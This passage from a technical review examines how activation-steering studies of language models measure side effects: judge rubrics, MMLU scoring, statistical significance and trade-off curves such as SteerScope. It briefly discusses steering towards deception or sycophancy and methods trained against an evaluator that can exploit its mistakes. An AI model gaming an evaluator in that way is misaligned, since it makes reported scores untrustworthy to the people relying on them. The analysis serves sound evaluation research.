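| AxBench, overall | 0 out of 2 |
| Concept and fluency only | Full marks |
| Fan and colleagues' categories | Failure |

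*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses the design in the fourth row. It follows AxBench but drops the instruction score because its models have no instruction tuning. This is sensible for models that only continue text, but the resulting score cannot detect a continuation that goes off topic. Two papers could both claim to balance the concept against text quality and still give the same off-topic answer completely different scores.

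Even AxBench's separate scores overlap. The concept prompt, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reprints, tells the judge to look for the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". But it also reserves the top score for "stronger and more natural integration", and a word repeated forty times hardly seems natural. Damaged text can therefore lose points on the concept score as well as the fluency score. Using a separate call for each score, as that paper does, stops the judge from basing one rating on another, but it does not resolve the contradiction in the prompt.

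All of these rubrics also score one response at a time, so a model steered towards animals can get full marks on every answer even if it writes about the same dog each time. *MAxBench* (2026) addresses this by listing the instances of a concept that appear across many responses and scoring their diversity. Strong steering tends to concentrate probability on a few extreme words, so it probably also reduces variety between responses, which AxBench's three scores do not measure.

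### Small losses disappear on a short scale

In the version of the rubric that Yang and colleagues use, a fluency score of 2 covers any text with "at most minor issues", so text that scores 2 may still be slightly damaged. If one method produces flawless text and another adds a slightly awkward phrase to every answer, both can average 2. Collecting more responses will not separate them, because the rubric gives both kinds of answer the same score.

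Results on a 100-point scale suggest that the detail lost on a three-point scale can matter. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and compared methods at a fixed level of coherence, searching for the steering strength α that reached it. At a coherence of 80, difference of means scored 74.8 for trait expression, and a vector trained to make prompted responses more likely scored 69.5. At the higher coherence that prompting achieved, the trained vector led by 51.8 to 34.8. A three-point scale might well give both coherence levels a 2, and a researcher could not then see that the better method depends on how much coherence one is willing to give up.

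A judge may not use a 100-point scale consistently enough for a score of 83 to mean something different from 80. Scores on this scale are therefore more useful when averaged over many responses than individually.

### When the target style looks like damage

Some steering targets conflict with the judge's rubric, most clearly when the target is a language. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to answer in languages other than English, they had to change the coherence prompt because it required proper English and would have penalised a perfect answer in French.

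A judge can also mark down a response for its style. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that responses with low coherence scores often contained words entirely in capitals and few line breaks. This was common for passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, but less so for evil ones. Writing in capitals is a plausible way to sound passionate, so part of the measured drop in coherence may be the intended effect. Human readers in that study largely agreed with the judge about coherence, so the problem may be how coherence is defined rather than how the judge applies it.

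One way to check whether the judge is penalizing style is to have it score unsteered text that already has the target style, such as passionate speeches by people. If those also score badly, the rubric is measuring style. Steered text scoring below those speeches is better evidence of damage than steered text scoring below the model's usual neutral prose.

### Changing the judge

Many papers use AxBench's rubric with a different judge. *Steerable by Design* uses GPT-5.6-luna, *MAxBench* uses Qwen-3.6-27B, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A newer judge may well be more accurate, but an overall score of 0.9 from one judge need not be equivalent to 0.9 from another. Authors who switch judges therefore need to rescore their baselines instead of copying the scores from the leaderboard.

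*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much the choice of judge matters for steered text. Two judges from different model families compared steered responses with unsteered ones, choosing one or declaring a tie. Across 7,200 comparisons, they gave the same verdict 59.2% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.39. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 73.0%. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges. The judges agreed more on which methods worked than on individual comparisons. These verdicts were about human values, though, and fluency may be easier to judge.

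The same judge, given the same prompt, can score a borderline response 1 and then 2 if it samples its answer instead of always choosing the most probable one. Averaging repeated scores reduces this error but doesn't remove the effect of a judge's consistent preferences, and *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering studies often use the same model to generate and evaluate text. The risk is greater when a method trains against a judge's scores, because it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Steerable by Design* reduces this risk by training its attacker against a small local judge and taking every reported score from a larger one, but the small judge learned from the larger one's ratings and may share some of its errors.

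### Discarding incoherent answers

Coherence scores can also filter training data. Heyman and Vandeputte remove responses that score below half marks for coherence from most of their training data, so that their method learns from successful examples. This does not distort the test scores, because they do not filter the test responses.

A filter on the test responses would be much more harmful. Take a made-up case with 100 responses at each of two strengths:

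| | Moderate α | Strong α |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent responses | 95 | 40 |
| Coherent and showing the target behaviour | 57 | 30 |
| Success rate after discarding incoherent responses | 60% | 75% |
| Success rate over all responses | 57% | 30% |

The strong setting looks better after filtering, even though it gives a user barely half as many good answers, because the success rate counts only the responses that passed the filter. AxBench avoids this problem by making the whole score zero when the fluency score is zero. Researchers who do filter can mostly fix the problem by reporting how many responses they discarded at each strength.

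### Agreement with human readers

Several studies have compared language-model judges with human raters on steered text, and most found moderate to good agreement. For fluency, one of the more informative figures is the kappa of 0.62 from Macocco and colleagues' blind ratings.

*MetaSteer* found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement) between GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator, but on only 50 outputs. In *Steering at the Source*, people agreed with the judge on 91.7% of 120 pairwise coherence judgments. Choosing the more coherent of two answers is usually easier than scoring each one, so this result is weaker evidence that absolute scores are accurate.

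Fluency also seems to be harder to judge than many targets of steering. *Steering Without Breaking* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of from left to right. Human annotators accepted 99% of its labels for sentiment and 97% for topic, but only 73% for fluency. Because they saw each label and marked whether they agreed with it, agreement was probably higher than if they had rated the texts from scratch. But the sample deliberately covered all five fluency levels, so it contained a larger share of difficult cases than a typical set of responses. If this difference is general, papers measure the intended effect of steering more accurately than the loss of fluency.

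The concept score can be just as blatantly wrong, however. Jørgensen and Hansen found several outputs that fully matched the target label but received a concept score of 0. They also ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates, who gave somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured particular steering methods, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

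### Which differences are large enough?

The main argument for judges is that they can detect failures the other measures miss. For example, a judge can detect that the bridesmaid answer ignores the request, even though its output perplexity would probably be normal. Scoring every response in a sweep is also affordable with a judge but not with human readers.

A judge's mistakes on individual responses matter less when researchers average over a large benchmark. AxBench scores 2,500 held-out responses per method in each setting, and the difference of about 0.65 between prompting and difference of means is far too large to come from random rating errors. Small leads are less certain. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for FLAS on new concepts with the 2-billion-parameter model. If the interval for the 9-billion-parameter model is about as wide, FLAS's lead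 of 0.022 over prompting on that model could easily be chance. The interval also reflects only the variation between concepts. A second judge could change both methods' scores, and by different amounts if it penalized one method's typical mistakes more heavily.

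## What do capability benchmarks detect, and what do they miss?

A language-model judge can give a fluent wrong answer full marks. The coherence prompt in *Steering at the Source* allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Measuring lost knowledge or reasoning requires questions with known answers, which capability benchmarks supply. Researchers run the same questions with and without the steering vector and compare accuracy.

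Steering papers mostly use MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

### Scoring the same question in different ways

Researchers can score MMLU without having the model write anything. They give it the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then count whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest next-token probability as its answer. They can also have the model generate a letter, or reason in writing and then state its answer in a fixed format.

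| How researchers read the answer | What costs the model the point |
|---|---|
| Option probabilities | A wrong letter is more probable than the right one |
| One generated letter | The model writes a wrong letter, or something other than a letter |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | The reasoning fails, or the model never states an answer in the required format |

Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives the answer options is the most lenient method. Suppose the right answer is A, and the unsteered model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A strong joy vector moves 96% of the probability to words such as "joyful" and shrinks everything else in proportion, so the letters now have probabilities of 0.020, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. A is still the most likely of the four, so the answer counts as correct, although a model that had to write its answer would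 almost certainly write a word such as "joyful".

Steering changes this score only if it changes which letter ranks highest. In the example, B overtakes A only if steering raises B's logit by about 0.92 more than A's, since log(0.50/0.20) ≈ 0.92. There is no obvious reason for a joy vector to favour one letter over another, though it may do so indirectly by disrupting the computation that leads to the answer.

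### Two results that seem to conflict

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into edits to several SAE features. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature.

The researchers used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and a response without a valid answer tag counted as wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning for coherence and the requested behaviour, each on a five-point scale. The control was the unsteered model with no instruction about behaviour.

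| | Control | Simple prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Compared with the control, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 points on the larger one. The paper's main comparison is with simple prompting, which makes the losses look slightly larger (19.9 and 13.5 points).

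Accuracy also varied widely around these averages, depending on the trait. On the 8B model, it stayed at 60.8% when Auto Steer made the model concise or diplomatic, but fell to 32.2% for humour and, oddly, to 24.7% for being educational and accessible.

Prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce accuracy, so the behaviours themselves probably did not cause the loss. Prompting also changed behaviour less, but that does not seem to explain why it preserved accuracy. On the 8B model, combining prompting with Auto Steer changed behaviour the most, yet lowered accuracy less than Auto Steer alone.

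In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with difference-of-means vectors for six personas, in both directions. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered score for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed.

In the sample outputs, with a system prompt asking for humour, Qwen's answer to a question about recycling scored 78 out of 100 for coherence without steering, 46 at α = 1 and 11 at α = 1.5. At α = 2 it scored 2 and consisted largely of the word "like". A defeatist answer about a missed deadline still scored 37 at α = 2.5. Overall, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when the vector amplified a trait than when it suppressed one, while MMLU scores barely changed in either case.

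### Why the two results differ

Izawa and colleagues had their models generate the MMLU answers, so option-probability scoring does not explain the flat results. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Weaker steering is not a convincing explanation for the difference either. The two strengths have no common unit, because Izawa and colleagues multiplied a raw difference of means at one layer, while Auto Steer set values for several features. Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer's default strength and did not report its size as a distance in activation space. But the persona vectors were strong enough to bring coherence close to zero in some answers. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since MMLU was also stable on Llama-3.1-8B.

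Answer length is the most likely explanation. Under Auto Steer, the model had to sustain a coherent argument for a whole passage and then end with a valid tag. *Steering at the Source* does not give its MMLU prompt, but a single letter is a common answer format, and it leaves almost no text in which damage can build up.

The choice of steered tokens could widen this gap. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, and a model predicts the first token of its response from the last token of the prompt. If an implementation starts adding the vector at the first generated token, steering would not affect a one-letter answer. The drop in MMLU accuracy with the hallucination vector suggests that steering did affect the answers here, but the vector may have acted at one position instead of hundreds.

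This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different methods to build their vectors and targeted different behaviours. A direct test would score one steered model on the same questions both ways at every strength.

### Lost knowledge or a missing answer?

When a missing answer counts as wrong, accuracy is the share of responses with a valid answer times the accuracy of those responses. Suppose the 8B control always gave a valid answer, and Auto Steer left the accuracy of valid answers at 64.1%. If 28% of the steered responses lacked a valid answer tag, accuracy would fall to 46.3% without any loss of knowledge. On the 70B model, missing tags in 14% of responses would be enough to explain the drop.

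Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. In both models, they found a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy across individual responses. Accuracy was 30% to 35% for responses with the lowest coherence scores and 70% to 90% for those with the highest.

This is weak evidence about reasoning, because incoherent responses often lacked the tag and so counted as wrong automatically. Hard questions can also cause both muddled reasoning and wrong answers without steering. Reporting missing and wrong answers separately would show whether steering had damaged the model's knowledge or only its ability to finish an answer, although both are about equally useless to a user.

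Refusals can also be mistaken for lost knowledge. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports lower scores on factual-recall and reasoning benchmarks after steering Phi-3 Mini with SAE features. The researchers found no refusals on the benchmark questions, so something else caused the drop.

### Anthropic's safe range in 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early sweep of steering strengths, suggested that moderate steering preserves capability and strong steering damages it. It tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, and for most of them it also held on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

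This is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and a factor of 5 in that SAE's units doesn't translate into a safe strength anywhere else.

The scoring method is still useful because it can detect declines that greedy decoding might miss. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each question and used the proportion that were correct as the score. If steering reduces a model from ten correct answers to six, the score for that question falls from 1 to 0.6, even though greedy decoding could still give the correct answer.

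Sampling also adds noise, and Anthropic says option probabilities would have been more precise. But those probabilities would have hidden any failure to produce a letter. The steering vector also acted on both the question and the answer, so some of the loss at high steering factors may have come from how the model processed the question.

MMLU missed other changes inside the safe range. As the steering factor for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, a gender-bias score rose by 10% and an age-bias score by 13%.

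The *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* by Durmus and colleagues (2024) gives examples of the same feature's effect on ordinary text. The model had to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a steering factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a short explanation of gender in nursing. At 12, it discussed the number of women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. Most of that answer was still readable English.

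### Is the persona-vectors loss small?

*Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) prompted a public disagreement about how much MMLU loss counts as small. The researchers finetuned models on data that made them more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and tried two remedies. Inference-time steering subtracts the trait's vector while the finetuned model generates text. Preventative steering adds the vector only during finetuning, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction.

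The researchers acknowledged that inference-time steering made the model "less intelligent". They reported "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU from preventative steering.

One commenter asked whether the results supported that description. The commenter pointed out that in the plot for evil, a coefficient of 1 cut the trait score from about 90% to 50% but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost about 8 of its 33 points above chance, or nearly a quarter.

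But those figures probably describe inference-time steering. The plots for the two methods appear side by side, and the caption's warning about lost capability refers to the inference-time method. If so, the commenter was right that the loss was substantial but attributed it to the wrong method.

Another commenter asked whether preventative steering would harm a model trained on harmless data, and one of the researchers replied with MMLU scores. The model scored 72.4 before finetuning, 68.8 after finetuning on correct medical answers without steering, and 72.3 after the same finetuning with the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.

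All three figures come from models steered during training, so no vector was active during the test. They support the claim about preventative steering, but they don't measure how much capability a model loses when a vector is added while it answers, and they leave the objection about the eight-point drop unanswered.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares the two methods on one task. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. They then used each method to bring hallucination back to its original level.

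| | Coefficient | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | 6% | Baseline |
| Finetuning alone | 0 | 93% | Not the source of the main loss |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | Largely preserved |

Preventative steering still lowered the score on the new facts by 14 points, and MMLU did not detect the drop because its questions don't cover those facts. A stable MMLU score is little evidence that a model has kept knowledge the benchmark doesn't test, including whatever a developer has just added.

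The follow-up's MMLU loss from inference-time steering does not necessarily contradict *Steering at the Source*, although both used the same Qwen model and the same kind of vector. The follow-up steered every layer instead of one, so the steering added up across layers. It also used the vector for hallucination, the one persona for which Izawa and colleagues saw a larger change in MMLU.

### How small a loss can a benchmark show?

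If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 66% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34/500), or about 2.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3.0 points, so a drop has to reach almost 6 points before it is clearly distinguishable from chance. With all 14,000 or so MMLU questions, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points.

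A paired comparison can be much more precise, because the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If steering turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right on a benchmark of n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately √(b + c)/n. The table shows two ways of losing two points on 500 questions.

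| Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Change in accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | −2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 60 | 50 | −2.0 points | 2.1 points |

The loss in the top row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss in the bottom row easily could be. Pairing therefore helps most when steering changes few answers, and it only requires researchers to keep the result for each question. The number of changed results is also useful because a small drop in accuracy can hide many changes. In the bottom row, accuracy fell by only two points, even though steering changed whether the model was right on 110 questions.

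*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions per test. One aim of the steering was to stop models refusing harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU accuracy started at 55% and fell by 7 points with a difference-of-means vector and by 8 points with a vector trained to make example answers more likely. The paper reported neither drop as significant and concluded that general abilities largely survived.

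An ordinary unpaired test on 500 questions would put those losses at about 2.2 and 2.5 standard errors, which normally counts as significant. Goyal and Daumé averaged three runs but did not describe their test. A correction for the many combinations of method and model could explain why they found the losses not significant. Their result still doesn't rule out serious damage, since a simple 95% interval for the seven-point drop runs from about 1 to 13 points.

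The Auto Steer losses are large by this standard. If repeating the 171 questions for different behaviours adds no information, a score of 66% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Drops of 18 and 12 points are still hard to attribute to chance, especially since every condition used the same questions. Simple prompting's two-point lead over the control on the 8B model is much less certain.

A test also can't reveal a loss if the unsteered model already scores near the bottom. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma-2-2B started at 29% on MMLU, only four points above guessing. It scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, because it didn't format its answers as the scoring program required. The GSM8K score stayed at 0% with steering, as it would have however badly steering damaged the model's arithmetic. Under more lenient grading, the model performed similarly with and without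 steering.

### Mathematics, instruction following and longer answers

In mathematics problems, a model has to build on intermediate results it has already written, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model never corrects itself. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it solves about 90% of problems. At 97% per step, it solves only about 74%. SteerScope includes MATH as well as MMLU, which gives it a better chance of detecting this kind of damage.

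Mathematics scores don't always fall first. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, when Llama-3.1-8B was steered with the difference of means, its MMLU score fell by 7 points while its GSM8K score rose by 5, a gain that could easily be chance. With the trained vector on Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU fell by 29 points and GSM8K by 17.

MMLU and GSM8K can also miss a large change in ordinary writing. Goyal and Daumé used ReFT-r1 to make Qwen2.5-7B rely more on information supplied in the prompt. The MMLU score rose by 1 point and the GSM8K score fell by 3, but output perplexity on everyday requests rose from 3.8 to about 14.8. Output perplexity can mislead, but a fourfold rise is a good reason to read the responses.

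Instruction-following tests such as IFEval can catch a model that ignores its instructions, which a one-letter MMLU answer rarely reveals. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Izawa and colleagues saw a modest decline in IFEval scores under steering, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. The scores probably fell later in part because IFEval can pass gibberish. An answer that repeats "like" 400 times satisfies an instruction to write at least 300 words.

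The choice of test can change which steering method looks best. Izawa and colleagues compared steering the residual stream with steering only three attention heads. They scored each method on how much it could increase or suppress a trait while keeping coherence above 80, and steering the three heads came first in 20 of 24 comparisons. But steering the residual stream sometimes preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better when the trait being amplified was evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Researchers who reported only those benchmarks could therefore recommend the method that produces less coherent text.

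## What do full strength sweeps show?

A steering method's rank can change with the test and with the strength at which each method runs, so comparing methods at one strength each is risky even when the tests are good. A sweep measures each method at many strengths.

### Building and reading a trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher runs the steered model on the same prompts at every strength and measures the steering effect and the loss in fluency or capability, both relative to the unsteered model. Each strength gives one point, with effect on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, and a line joins the points in order of strength. The line starts at zero on both axes.

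Plotting the loss in fluency or capability against the steering effect leaves the coefficient off both axes. A vector twice as long traces the same curve at half the coefficients, so conflicting conventions for α don't affect the comparison, provided the axes measure the same things. The slope shows how much more fluency or capability is lost for a little more effect. It usually steepens as steering gets stronger, and past some strength the effect may fall while the loss keeps growing, so the curve bends back. There is no reason to use those strengths, because weaker steering gives the same effect with less loss.

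Here are two made-up methods:

| Strength | Method A: effect, cost | Method B: effect, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4, 0.02 | 0.3, 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.9, 0.06 | 0.7, 0.10 |
| Strong | 1.2, 0.15 | 1.3, 0.25 |
| Very strong | 0.7, 0.40 | 0.8, 0.50 |

One point dominates another if it has a larger effect and a smaller loss of fluency or capability. A's medium setting dominates both B's medium setting and A's own very strong setting. No point dominates B's strong setting, which is the only one that reaches an effect of 1.3. A is therefore the better method up to an effect of 1.2, and B is the only choice beyond that. Someone who compared only A's weak setting with B's strong one would report that B has more than three times the effect.

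One method dominates another outright if, for every point on the second method's curve, some point on the first's has a stronger steering effect and a smaller loss of fluency or capability. This is much harder than being undominated, since a method that barely reduces fluency or capability can be undominated even with very little steering effect.

### How SteerScope measures cost

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope around curves of this kind. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. Prompting and finetuning have no strength setting, so each contributes a single point. Methods that steer one layer used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one, so differences between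 the two models' results may come from steering depth as well as model size.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the steering effect, using a concept score from 0 to 2 that GPT-4o-mini assigns. Three describe the method itself: how well its effect carries over to other languages, how much of the effect remains with less training data, and how much it varies with the choice of training examples. The other eleven measure unwanted side effects.

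| Kind of cost | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Judged text | Fluency; relevance to the instruction |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU; SuperGLUE (language understanding); the easiest MATH problems |
| Checkable instructions | IFEval |
| Truthfulness and bias | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); two scores from BBQ (social stereotypes) |
| Safety | Success rate of harmful requests; refusals of harmless ones |

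The composite cost is the equal-weight mean of the eleven losses, each divided by the range of its metric:

composite = (1/11) · Σ (loss on metric j / range of metric j)

A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics lost ten percentage points of their ranges on average. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so a gain on one metric can hide a loss on another.

A low composite doesn't guarantee readable text. The metrics are weighted equally, so fluency has little influence. If steering turned flawless prose into gibberish, the drop in fluency from 2 to 0 would add only 0.09 to the composite. Five of the other metrics (MMLU, SuperGLUE, TruthfulQA and the two bias scores) use option probabilities, which can hide this kind of collapse. Gibberish might even improve the safety scores, because it gives an attacker nothing useful.

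### No method beat prompting on both counts

On both models, composite cost generally rose with effect for methods with an adjustable strength. No activation steering method reached a higher concept score than the prompting baseline without also having a higher composite cost. The baseline uses an instruction written for each concept by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

A-PSR, the method trained to reproduce a prompt's effect at every layer, was among the strongest methods. At the strength with the best harmonic-mean score, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.30 on the 9-billion-parameter model, at composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting had a smaller effect and a smaller composite cost, so neither method was better on both measures. Steering may still be useful when someone needs more of a concept than prompting delivers and is willing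 to accept the higher composite cost.

The results are much worse for the simplest vectors. The next table comes from the English part of SteerScope's language test, which used 50 concepts with 20 instructions each. Each entry lists concept gain, relevance loss and fluency loss, in that order, as changes in scores that run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 0.11, 0.01 | 1.08, 0.04, 0.04 |
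| Simple prompting | 0.77, 0.30, 0.02 | 1.45, 0.51, −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 0.48, 0.07 | 1.41, 0.20, 0.10 |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.48, 0.17 | 1.39, 0.66, 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68, 0.32, 0.21 | 1.24, 0.91, 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.27, 0.26 | 0.46, 0.38, 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.16, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Linear probe | 0.11, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.15, 0.16 |

On the smaller model, steering with the difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 points and lowered the fluency score by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96, about three times as much, and lowered fluency by only 0.01. It also kept the answers more relevant.

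The choice between prompting and A-PSR is closer, and it depends on the model. On the smaller model, A-PSR gained 0.36 more concept points than prompting but lost 0.37 more points of relevance. On the larger model, it gained 0.33 more concept points and lost only 0.16 more points of relevance.

Prompting also has trade-offs. The simple prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. The larger model followed this instruction, which produced the highest concept gain in the table and a large loss of relevance. Rewording a prompt can therefore adjust the strength of the concept, but only crudely, not by a precise amount such as 10%.

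These figures also help explain how A-PSR can lead on AxBench's scores without dominating. Its relevance and fluency losses would account for about 0.025 of the composite on the smaller model and 0.014 on the larger. The remaining nine metrics must then have lost roughly 10 and 13 percentage points on average. This calculation is rough because the composite and the table use different sets of concepts and prompts, but it places most of A-PSR's losses in areas that AxBench doesn't measure.

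### Why learned methods did better

Activation methods that learn their intervention by training generally had better curves than those that compute a direction from activation statistics. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training supplies feedback about the task, while a difference of means or an SAE feature does not constrain what the model will do once steered.

Computing a difference of means involves no test of whether adding the vector makes the model ignore its instructions. Training a vector on example answers does test this, at least indirectly, because a vector that made good answers improbable would get a high loss. Training can therefore favour directions that produce the concept with less disturbance. Prompting has a similar advantage, since it relies on instruction-following that the model has already learned.

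The linear probe is an exception. It is also trained, but only to tell activations with the concept from those without it, and its effect was even smaller than that of the difference of means. Training seems to help when it targets the text the model should write.

Even a trained vector can steer poorly. SSV, a single vector trained on example answers, gained 0.71 concept points on the smaller model but only 0.19 on the larger, where it lost 0.70 points of relevance. Poor tuning may explain the weaker result, since SSV used the same learning rate on both models. The best learned methods are also more flexible than a single fixed vector. A-PSR acts at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token, so training is not the only thing that separates it from a difference of means.

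### Small gains at low strength

At low strengths, a few interventions improved metrics unrelated to the target concept. To find out why, Yang and colleagues steered the smaller model in both directions and measured its MMLU score. When they reversed the vector, some of the gains vanished and others became losses.

The reversed vector did not help, so a small disturbance alone does not explain the gain. The first-order term in the loss predicts this asymmetry, although MMLU accuracy is not the same as loss. Yang and colleagues interpret it as entanglement, meaning that the direction for a concept overlaps with something the model uses to answer questions. A simpler explanation is that the vector may have made the model favor certain answer letters, which would affect scores based on option probabilities. The test covered one benchmark on one model, so it is not clear how common such gains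 are.

### How far the verdict depends on the weights

How much each of the eleven costs matters can depend on the application. A company that runs a homework helper might weight mathematics most heavily and jailbreaks very little. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked, for each set, whether any tested point beat prompting on both concept score and weighted cost.

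| How the weights were drawn | Prompting undominated, 2B | Prompting undominated, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every set of weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

A rival with a higher concept score dominates prompting only if its weighted cost is lower, which requires

Σ wⱼ·(rival's loss on metric j − prompting's loss on metric j) < 0

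Suppose the rival does worse than prompting by 0.10 on ten metrics and better by 0.05 on the eleventh. It wins only if the eleventh metric gets more than two thirds of the total weight. The chance of that is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, when every set of weights is equally likely, and about 1 in 60 under the lopsided weights in the bottom row. With many rivals and eleven metrics, there are many chances for a win like this, so the lower figures in the bottom row are not surprising.

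The test shows convincingly that equal weighting did not create the result. But it only checks whether prompting is undominated, and a method that does little damage to fluency and capability passes that easily. It also leaves the choice of metrics untested. The curve for a single capability is more informative for someone who cares mainly about that capability, because individual methods sometimes beat prompting there.

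Which methods looked most damaging often depended on the metric. Agreement between metrics was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one. Yang and colleagues think the smaller model may fail many of the harder questions even without steering, which would leave less room for its scores to fall. The main exception on the larger model was refusals of harmless requests, since methods that did badly on that metric did not tend to do badly on the others.

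### The same strength in another language, or with less data

A strength curve describes only the prompts it was measured on. Yang and colleagues fixed each method's strength and repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, 13 methods (counting prompting and finetuning) had a large enough effect in English to compare. Most kept their concept gains in the other languages, but 11 lost more relevance than in English and 9 lost more fluency. For the difference of means, the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58, so anyone who chose that strength on English prompts would badly underestimate the damage to a Korean user's answers. On the larger model, the same loss rose only from 0.14 to 0.20.

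The curve also depends on how much labelled data the steering method uses, whereas a prompt needs none. With the full 144 examples per concept, A-PSR improved the harmonic-mean score more than prompting, by 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger. With 24 examples, prompting improved it more, by 0.79 against 0.63 on the smaller model and 1.06 against 0.91 on the larger. The comparison is a little unfair to A-PSR because its strength stayed at the value chosen with full data, and the two tests also sampled text differently.

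### A trait score that rises and then falls

SteerScope mostly steers towards topics. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) instead steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups: stock characters such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They applied difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance.

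The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the strongest settings. On a trade-off plot, these results form a curve that bends back on itself.

The decline differs from the S-curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, probably because a string of happy words can count as joy, whereas it is hard to show agreeableness or deception without coherent sentences. The exceptions fit this explanation, since the minority of behaviours that benefited from stronger steering were mostly matters of formatting, such as double spacing, which can be present even in incoherent text.

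Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model to play the part:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
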